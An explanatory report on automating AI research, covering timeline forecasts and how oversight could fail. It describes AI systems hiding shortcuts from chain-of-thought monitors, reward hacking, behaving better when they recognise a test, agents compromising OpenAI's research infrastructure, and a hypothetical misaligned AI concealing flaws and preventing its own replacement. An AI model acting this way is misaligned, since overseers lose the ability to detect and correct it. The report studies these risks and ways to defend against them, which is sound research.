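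How high a cap is matters as much as whether one exists. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort. With an elasticity of 0.9, close to one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the cap would be 512 times the starting level, and a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 17-fold. If their estimate near zero is right, a thousand times as many AI researchers would hardly speed up research without more chips.

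## How likely and how soon do researchers think it is?

Forecasts of automated AI research range from 2027 to after 2033, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different things. Clark gave a probability in spring 2026. That November, after METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, much earlier. In his newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. Greenblatt's forecast, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), is more than a year older.

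METR (2025) surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a much larger panel.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, spring 2026 | An AI system exists that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
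| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI (a "superhuman AI researcher") | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
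| Greenblatt, August 2025 | AI can fully automate AI research and development | About 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| METR's panel, 2025 | AI progress is three times as fast as in 2018–2023 over some two-year period before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every desk job | 80% before 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2050 |

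Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The event Clark forecasts would happen once a system could build its successor, even if no company allowed it to. To count as superhuman, an AI researcher would only have to outperform human researchers working without AI. People might still be able to improve its work, and a company would then have good reason to keep some of them.

METR asked about the speed of AI progress, whether or not people still do part of the research. Other forecasts are about losing control of AI. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. That is a much more alarming prediction than a forecast of automated research, and the two dates aren't comparable.

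### The case for 2027 or 2028

Clark bases his forecast mainly on his view that most progress in AI comes from engineering, much of which models can already do. He thinks that if models keep improving as they get larger, they may also become creative enough to replace researchers at finding new directions. He expects a small model to be the first to train its successor from start to finish, perhaps within a year or two, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many people. He acknowledges that it is not yet clear how much research AI can automate beyond engineering, so his 60% estimate depends heavily on whether models' research judgement also improves or turns out not to matter much.

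Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He gave no date or probability. He has seen models and experiments that outside forecasters have not, but nobody outside the company can check how well they support his expectation.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They infer from it that AI alone has made progress at the company 1.7 times as fast as before. Their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%, even under the assumptions of Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member. Among the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

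Most of these methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The dates also depend on how quickly AI's contribution has been growing. When Lifland and colleagues added the assumption that AI was already making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, the model's date moved later, because that would mean slower growth since then.

A simpler calculation by the AI Futures Project in August shows how much such dates depend on the assumed pace of improvement. It estimates when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would give up its human programmers to keep using for coding. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over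 four doublings, or about 21 months, so the date would be around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would be November 2027.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but not the most likely outcome. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

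### The case for later dates

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that forecasters have read too much into METR's report. The report is about AI research, and gives no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, where a shortage of data could slow progress. This is a strong objection to the 35% to 65% forecast, but a much weaker one to the forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027.

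Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers as productive as they think. The twelvefold speed-up that staff reported in October came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. This calculation is consistent with assuming that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, because some work is duplicated. On that assumption, the remaining 2% working seven times as fast would achieve about as much as a team 50 times as large working at normal speed (√50 ≈ 7).

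OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. By the same rule, keeping 60% of the team implies a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so this measures only the gain from newer models, and comparing it directly with Anthropic's twelvefold figure exaggerates the difference. The OpenAI result still makes very large speed-ups harder to believe, because people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than in an emoji poll.

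Tadepalli also argues that better internal models do not give a developer a decisive advantage. Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models have largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on public benchmarks, whereas a decisive advantage should have left the company further behind. Tadepalli accepts that it may still be behind on unreleased models.

Older objections rarely include dates. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued that diminishing returns and other basic constraints would prevent AI from rapidly improving itself beyond human understanding and control. His argument concerns what happens after AI research is automated, so it could hold even if AI takes over the research in 2027. The shadow evaluations, which Sayash Kapoor worked on, provide better evidence against early automation, because the agents failed at deciding what to do when their ideas stopped working.

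Der Spiegel (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang thought that algorithmic self-improvement still depended on humans, partly because of how AI systems get their goals. Computer scientist Jeff Clune told the magazine that solutions exist for every remaining obstacle and only need refinement. He compared self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, just before it improved dramatically. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't show that research judgement will improve in the same way.

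### Company researchers and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason was that it would speed up every other risk.

The interviewers asked how automation would happen, not when, and the few researchers who mentioned timing discussed different milestones. One company researcher thought the length of task that models can complete might need to double five more times to reach 40 hours. At four months per doubling, this would take until about spring 2027. A doctoral student expected AI to find significantly more efficient pretraining methods within one or two years, but doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking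 ideas. The student argued that most ideas are mediocre and that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical rather than the rare exceptions.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. The two groups disagreed less about whether it was possible at all, since only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Sixteen of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth.

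Both groups have reasons to be biased. Company researchers have seen unreleased models and watched earlier objections fail, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Their employers also need investors, who may reward exaggerated promises. Academics don't have to persuade investors, but peer review rewards criticism, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics also remember decades of failed predictions about AI, which are a good reason for caution but provide little evidence about today's models.

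The figure of 20 out of 25 may greatly overstate how common the worry is among AI researchers as a whole, because the participants were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts. People who take the subject seriously were probably also more willing to spend an hour discussing it. The figure does show that the worry is common among researchers who have thought about automation.

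Independent forecasters have their own incentives. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and an early forecast makes that call more urgent. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. But they publish their assumptions and grade their past predictions, so others can see where they go wrong.

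### What the panels expected

METR's panel had to forecast whether "effective compute" would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute grows when developers use more compute or better methods. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its methods need half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

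The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together when METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The median probability of a threefold acceleration was then 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. AI success on day-long tasks with clear goals would have changed their forecasts much less, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

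The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap did not close even when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The superforecasters expected physical barriers, technical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

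These medians come from only 18 participants, so they are a weak guide to what experts in general believed, even in 2025. The last two-year period that would count covers 2027 and 2028. METR more recently estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, though that estimate covers a single company and uses a different measure. Progress would have to speed up considerably more to reach a threefold acceleration.

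In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, conducted in April and May 2026, respondents gave an 80% chance that before 2100 AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens before 2100, their median year for it is 2050. These forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and about 20% by 2039. The dates seem much later than those in other forecasts, but AI research could be automated long before AI met this whole standard.

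### How earlier forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks with clear answers. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra already considered this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By the autumn, models could reportedly complete tasks that take a working week, which also put the company researcher's 40-hour milestone about half a year ahead of schedule.

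The Forecasting Research Institute's experts made a similar mistake. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%, partly because AIs would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028 only if time horizons doubled every 96 days, much faster than he expected. By late 2026, the 50% horizon was doubling about every 110 days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when its author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, they were a half to a third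 as long as on METR's.

*AI 2027* at first overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the group's estimate had risen to 70% to 90% of that pace. In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

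The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the boost was five months ahead of the scenario. Models improved a great deal in those months, but such a large reversal also shows that nobody can measure the boost well, and the 2027 forecasts depend on it.

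OpenAI set itself a target of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and judged by its own definition that it had succeeded. An intern only has to handle well-defined tasks, so meeting the target is weak evidence that OpenAI will build a full automated researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction and restates it precisely enough to be proved wrong, but judges it unlikely to come true.

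## How could AI research move faster than people can oversee it?

Forecasters disagree by years about when AI could take over AI research, but people could lose track of the research well before then. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is far from an explosion, yet the company's engineers were already producing eight times as much code. Oversight depends on more than speed. People may have too much to read (volume) or too little time before the next model arrives (time). They may not be able to follow the models' reasoning (opacity), and a flaw in one model may pass to the models it helps to build (inheritance). There is good evidence that volume is already a problem, but very little evidence about inheritance.

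### More work than people can read

Suppose each engineer at a company writes 100 lines of code a day, and a colleague needs an hour to review them. Everyone then spends an hour a day on review. If output rose eightfold, review would take eight hours, the whole working day. If each engineer could spend only four hours on review, 400 lines per engineer would go unread every day. After 50 working days, the backlog would be 20,000 lines per engineer, which would take 200 hours to review.

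Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can approve work without understanding it.

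They also looked for signs of strain in public AI projects by comparing code changes from early 2024 and spring 2026 in more than 2,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share software. By spring 2026, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. Per thousand lines, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments as in early 2024 on changes with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers were writing roughly as many comments as before on almost three times as much code.

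Automated reviewers may have caught the small mistakes first, so fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean less care. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. But for accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automation tools, the share reviewed by people fell from about half to under 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout. Frontier companies may work differently, though some of their staff describe the same trend. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, barely looks at raw code any more and thinks researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven work.

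The problem would be worse if people lost the ability to understand the work, because giving them more time to read it wouldn't be enough. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code, and on average they didn't save much time. These developers were learning something new, so the result may not apply to experts, but a company that automates most of its programming will also have fewer chances to train new experts.

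*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much more AI agents could write than people could read. Ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers who spent 40 hours a week just reading would read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of the total. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, that fraction will fall to about one millionth within four years.

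The assumed speed comes from a chip maker's demonstration, and agents in everyday use might be much slower. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, 99% of the output would go unread. More importantly, most of this text wouldn't be worth reading. Much of what an agent writes is false starts and routine calculation, and research managers don't follow every thought their human colleagues have either. The difficulty for overseers is finding the few passages that matter without reading the rest.

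### New models before the old ones are understood

Suppose a thorough evaluation of a new model takes 12 weeks. AI can do 8 weeks of that work ten times as fast, but outside testing, trials with volunteers and monitoring of early use still take the other 4 weeks, so the evaluation now takes 4.8 weeks. A company that produces a new model every 24 weeks can finish the evaluation well before its next model arrives. If its research becomes ten times as fast and a new model arrives every 2.4 weeks, it will have two newer models by the time it finishes evaluating the first.

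Lermen fears that AI could go from human-level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to study the systems and apply the lessons to their successors. This concern is based on reasoning about rapid growth rather than measurements of how long evaluations take, but some tests have already arrived late. METR's longer tasks came out about six months after Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown the old ones, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had both released more capable models.

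Cheng (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the skill didn't exist yet.

Safeguards that begin at release can also come too late. Companies use new models internally first, and a model that is helping to build its successor can do damage before any customer has used it. Bodkin and colleagues note that some recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public.

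A faster schedule doesn't always leave less time for each advance. A company that produces ten slightly better models a year instead of one much better one may be able to evaluate each more quickly. A company that needs more time to evaluate a model can also wait, although waiting would not make an unreadable model readable. But a company forgoes more progress with each week of delay when research is fast, and Chan and colleagues warn that time pressure can make people careless just as each decision becomes more important.

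### Reasoning that people can no longer follow

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text, usually with another AI model, to detect bad intentions or mistakes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o was an effective monitor despite being the weaker model, and reading o3-mini's reasoning could work far better than watching only its actions.

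Pachocki explains that the text can be informative because a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if training rewards only the result. OpenAI therefore tries never to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. It hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users, mainly so that nobody would press the company to make it more presentable. Monitoring the reasoning has never been a complete safeguard, since a model may act badly without reasoning about it first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from most of the leading developers, called the method promising but said that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

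It is now getting less reliable. Pachocki gives three reasons:

- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, so some of the training pressure reaches the reasoning too.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Models can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down, which leaves a monitor nothing to read.

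Better training methods might fix the first. The other two come from the models' growing abilities, so they are likely to get worse as AI research advances. Both already appear in OpenAI's newest models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that monitoring is substantially less effective for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra can do more without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes.

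Developers can also damage the method by penalising written reasoning that mentions cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes its tests half the time, while an attempt that cheats always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and the developer takes away 1 point if the reasoning mentions cheating. Honest attempts average 0.5 points, attempts that cheat and mention it get 0, and attempts that cheat without mentioning it get 1. Training would therefore favour hidden cheating over honest work, even though the developer meant to discourage cheating.

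Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage Cheng quotes, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

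If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that only searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the finding to explain why Google doesn't normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had similarly reported, a year and a half earlier, that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

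Automated research could make models more opaque without anyone intending it. Lermen points to methods that let a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. An automated researcher trying to reduce the compute used for reasoning might well adopt such a method, because a program can measure the reduction immediately, but the score wouldn't reflect the loss of readable reasoning.

Researchers might replace some of what they lose by looking inside the network. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it used probes, which are tools that detect particular patterns in a model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, though the model said so in only about 1%. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that combine written reasoning with this kind of internal evidence. He still expects confidence in monitoring to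 be a growing bottleneck for overall AI progress.

### Flaws that pass to the next model

A model that helps to build its successor may write some of the training examples, score the successor's attempts and write the code that connects these steps. If it tends to give full marks to programs that pass their tests by a trick, training will reinforce that trick in the successor. The successor may then grade a third model's attempts and pass on the flaw in the same way, without any deliberate sabotage.

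Whether such a flaw grows depends on how much of it training and testing remove in each generation. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 task in 1,000. If each successor misbehaves one and a half times as often as its predecessor, the tenth will misbehave on almost 6% of tasks. If training and testing instead cut the rate by a fifth in each generation, the tenth successor will misbehave on about 1 task in 10,000.

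Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", but it gives no measurements. It says it is equally possible that models will be aligned well enough to discover new solutions, or to halt development if they can't.

The closest experimental evidence, cited by Lermen, is a study of how capabilities spread between models. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-source models on chemistry answers from frontier models with safeguards. The safeguards should have kept dangerous material out of those answers, but the open-source models still became better at dangerous chemistry. A model can therefore pick up something that nobody would notice by checking its training examples one at a time. The study doesn't show that bad intentions spread in the same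 way.

There is some evidence against steady compounding. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, yet Pachocki describes the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly better aligned. OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on agents by then, but people were still directing the work, so this is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor, which makes it harder to confirm that its alignment improved.

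Inherited flaws would take a lot of work to fix even if they never got worse. If a company finds a flaw in one model after that model has helped to train two more, it has to examine all three and may have to retrain the later ones. Bodkin and colleagues add that some flaws might be undetectable once they are in a trained model.

### Does automation create new kinds of risk?

Lermen argues, for three reasons, that these problems differ in kind from those of human research. First, people can follow the work only in extremely compressed form, such as summaries thousands of times shorter than the original, which other AI systems would have to write. Second, the process amplifies itself because it improves the ability to do AI research. Third, automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, because a program can score capabilities more easily than alignment.

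Lermen fears that together these could lead to an "unrecoverable alignment failure". Today a company that discovers a serious flaw in a model can return to an older version, retrain the model or stop using it. If a misaligned system were far more capable than people, it might conceal the flaw and prevent its own replacement, so that none of these remedies would work.

Self-amplification is the weakest part of the argument. In Lermen's model, the rate at which AI's research ability improves is a constant multiple of that ability:

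rate of improvement = k × research ability

With k fixed, research ability doubles at regular intervals, as in the borderline case of the feedback-loop models. Lermen acknowledges that chip shortages, slow experiments or diminishing returns could prevent even that. Human researchers have been improving computing power and algorithms exponentially for years, so exponential growth alone wouldn't be new.

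The other two parts don't depend on an explosion. People already struggle to keep up with the volume of code, and capabilities would be easier to score than alignment even if research stayed at its present speed. Automated AI research is most unusual in that the researcher, the thing it studies and often the reviewer are versions of the same model. A mistake they all share is much harder to catch than an ordinary human error.

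### Could AI do the overseeing?

One reply is that people don't need to read everything themselves. Programmers almost never read the machine code that runs on a chip, because they trust the compiler, which translates their code into machine code. Chan and colleagues compare automated research to the adoption of compilers, which let people write more complex software that still did roughly what they intended.

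AI systems also leave detailed records of their work, so whenever a company adds agents, it can add AI monitors to read those records. Under one proposal from Google DeepMind, monitors that use little compute would check all the work and pass uncertain cases to more capable monitors, and eventually to people.

Suppose agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor flags nine of the ten, along with 0.1% of the harmless actions. People then review about 1,000 cases instead of a million, which a small team could manage. If the agents and monitors improve together, the same team could oversee ten times as many actions.

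Random checks also work well at large volumes. The number of checks needed to find a common problem depends on how common it is, and hardly at all on how much work there is. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects have the problem, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% of projects have it, the same chance requires 90 checks. These figures are almost the same for a company with 10,000 projects and one with a million.

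Faster research could also produce better safety methods. Pachocki points out that past advances in alignment and monitoring have usually come from general progress in AI. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when developers built models that reason in writing. AI agents have outperformed human researchers on one well-defined alignment problem, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

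This is a strong reason not to assume that people will lose control once there is too much for them to read. But it depends on reliable monitors and on some way to tell whether the safety research has worked.

### Who checks the AI reviewers?

An automated reviewer of AI research has to exercise judgement, whereas a compiler has an exact specification and produces the same result from the same input. The reviewer can therefore be wrong in ways that nobody anticipated. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past incidents and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they affected users of claude.ai. Human engineers had missed every one of those bugs, so this is a useful gain.

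However, the result supports adding an AI reviewer, not dropping the human ones. Suppose people catch 80 of every 100 bugs and the AI then catches a third of the other 20. Together they miss about 13. The AI alone would miss about 67 if it caught a third of all 100. It might catch a much larger share of the bugs people usually find, but a test on bugs that people missed can't measure this.

Errors can also go unnoticed when the reviewer is a version of the model that did the work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. If both miss the same errors, the score can rise while those errors remain. Using a different developer's model, or an older and better understood one, would reduce this risk. GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini, which shows that the reviewer need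 not be the stronger model. But it did so by reading o3-mini's reasoning, a method that is becoming less dependable.

A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments and then checks whether its normal monitoring catches the attempt. Because the testers know what they planted, they can measure how often the monitors succeed and repeat the test with every new model. But they can only plant faults they can think of, and a capable model might recognise the test. The threat of sabotage isn't purely hypothetical, since OpenAI says some of its own agents interfered with its research infrastructure in July 2026.

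Rare faults are harder to catch with random checks. If one project in 10,000 contains deliberate sabotage, it would take about 46,000 random checks to have a 99% chance of finding a case. A monitor that looks for suspicious signs would need far fewer checks, but only if people act on its warnings. In the example with a million actions, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. Lermen warns that people stop paying attention after repeated false alarms, and stop double-checking a system that has been right many times in a row.

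### Is safety work as easy to score?

Much safety work lacks the kind of automatic score that helps automated researchers most. A program can't easily confirm that a model is honest, because a dishonest model might give the same answers during a test. Lermen cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

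A model that recognises a test might behave better only during the test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal in Mythos Preview associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved modestly more often. This suggests that ordinary tests made the model look slightly safer than it was. An automated researcher that trained models to do well on such tests could widen the gap between how safe they look and how safe they are. A Google DeepMind evaluation in 2025 concluded that frontier models did not yet show worrying levels of stealth or awareness of their situation, but those models are now more than a year old.

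Alignment also involves questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. Models have not yet shown much judgement about safety research, since most scored near chance on the *TASTE* benchmark.

The contrast between safety and capabilities research is a matter of degree. Choosing good research questions is hard to score in any field, and some safety work has clear answers. For example, a program can count how many planted acts of sabotage a monitor catches. Automation will probably speed up this kind of safety work a great deal. Companies could then mistake rapid progress on the parts of safety they can measure for progress on the rest.

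If capability research became ten times as fast and safety research only three times as fast, safety researchers would do three years' work in a year but face ten years' worth of new capabilities. Lermen also concludes from this asymmetry that automated oversight needs a trustworthy AI overseer, and that building one is itself an unsolved alignment problem. Relying on automated oversight is therefore partly circular, though less so if simple, well-tested monitors turn out to be enough.

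### Testing whether people still understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the models. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and questions the staff responsible for it. The audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. The auditors study the code, experiments and records before the staff know that they have been chosen.
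2. The staff get short notice, so that they can't learn the material at the last minute.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find documents but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses further development of the work and the release of any system that depends on it until the staff can show that they understand it.

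A department that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected systems. At least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, though no single person has to know everything. If the expert on an important system left, colleagues would have about two months to learn it before they had to stop extending it.

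The proposal would replace a vague worry with a rule that can stop work. Existing measures of automation, such as how often people correct an agent, don't show whether anyone understands the result or when a company should slow down. Audits could also change how people behave between meetings. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully.

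No company has tried it yet. Qualified auditors are scarce, and those whose work depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to fail it. A company under competitive pressure might gradually lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues suggest addressing these problems with mandatory outside audits, an independent review board, and a promise that individual employees won't suffer for a failure.

The audits would also miss some of the worst problems. Staff would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can currently do that fully. A team could therefore understand its training method perfectly, pass the audit and still produce a model with hidden flaws. Bodkin and colleagues call the audits an early warning and a brake, but accept that audits would not make automated research safe.

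A strict standard would also limit the speed of research, since a project could advance only as quickly as someone could understand it. People might accept broader explanations as projects grew, much as an engineer can understand an aircraft without knowing every bolt. But if nobody could explain an important result even in outline, the company would have to either give up the result or drop the standard.

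### How fast is too fast?

There is no particular speed of research at which oversight fails. The Google report that describes the hidden shortcuts also concludes that the company's AI research has not accelerated significantly from end to end. One misplaced penalty was enough to make a model's reasoning misleading. The volume of code can also become a problem early, because it can grow much faster than research progresses.

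A company could lose control of its research at only twice the previous speed if its staff approve work they haven't read and its models review one another without any outside test. At ten times the speed, it might still keep control if its models' reasoning stays readable, its monitors regularly catch faults planted to test them, and it waits for test results before letting a new model work on the next one. It would need to understand only a small part of the work in detail if it had good evidence about the rest.

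Extremely fast research would still make oversight harder. Some checks take a fixed amount of time, and errors that models share could spread through several model generations before anyone noticed. A company would also have to keep waiting for its checks to finish while competitors went ahead.

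## Could developers or governments slow the process in time?

The last part of human oversight is the ability to stop, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have used since July 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in three months, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Neither company stopped AI research altogether, and outsiders have had few ways to check how much either slowed down.

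### What happened when OpenAI restricted its own models

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs models' code in sealed-off environments during training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs tested the new safeguards.

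On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached "Critical", the highest risk level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company began requiring the most secure research environments for Astra. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

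These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips. For every 100 chips they used, other models used about 293. Astra-class models lost 59 and other models gained 50, so the total fell only from 393 to 384, or about 2%.

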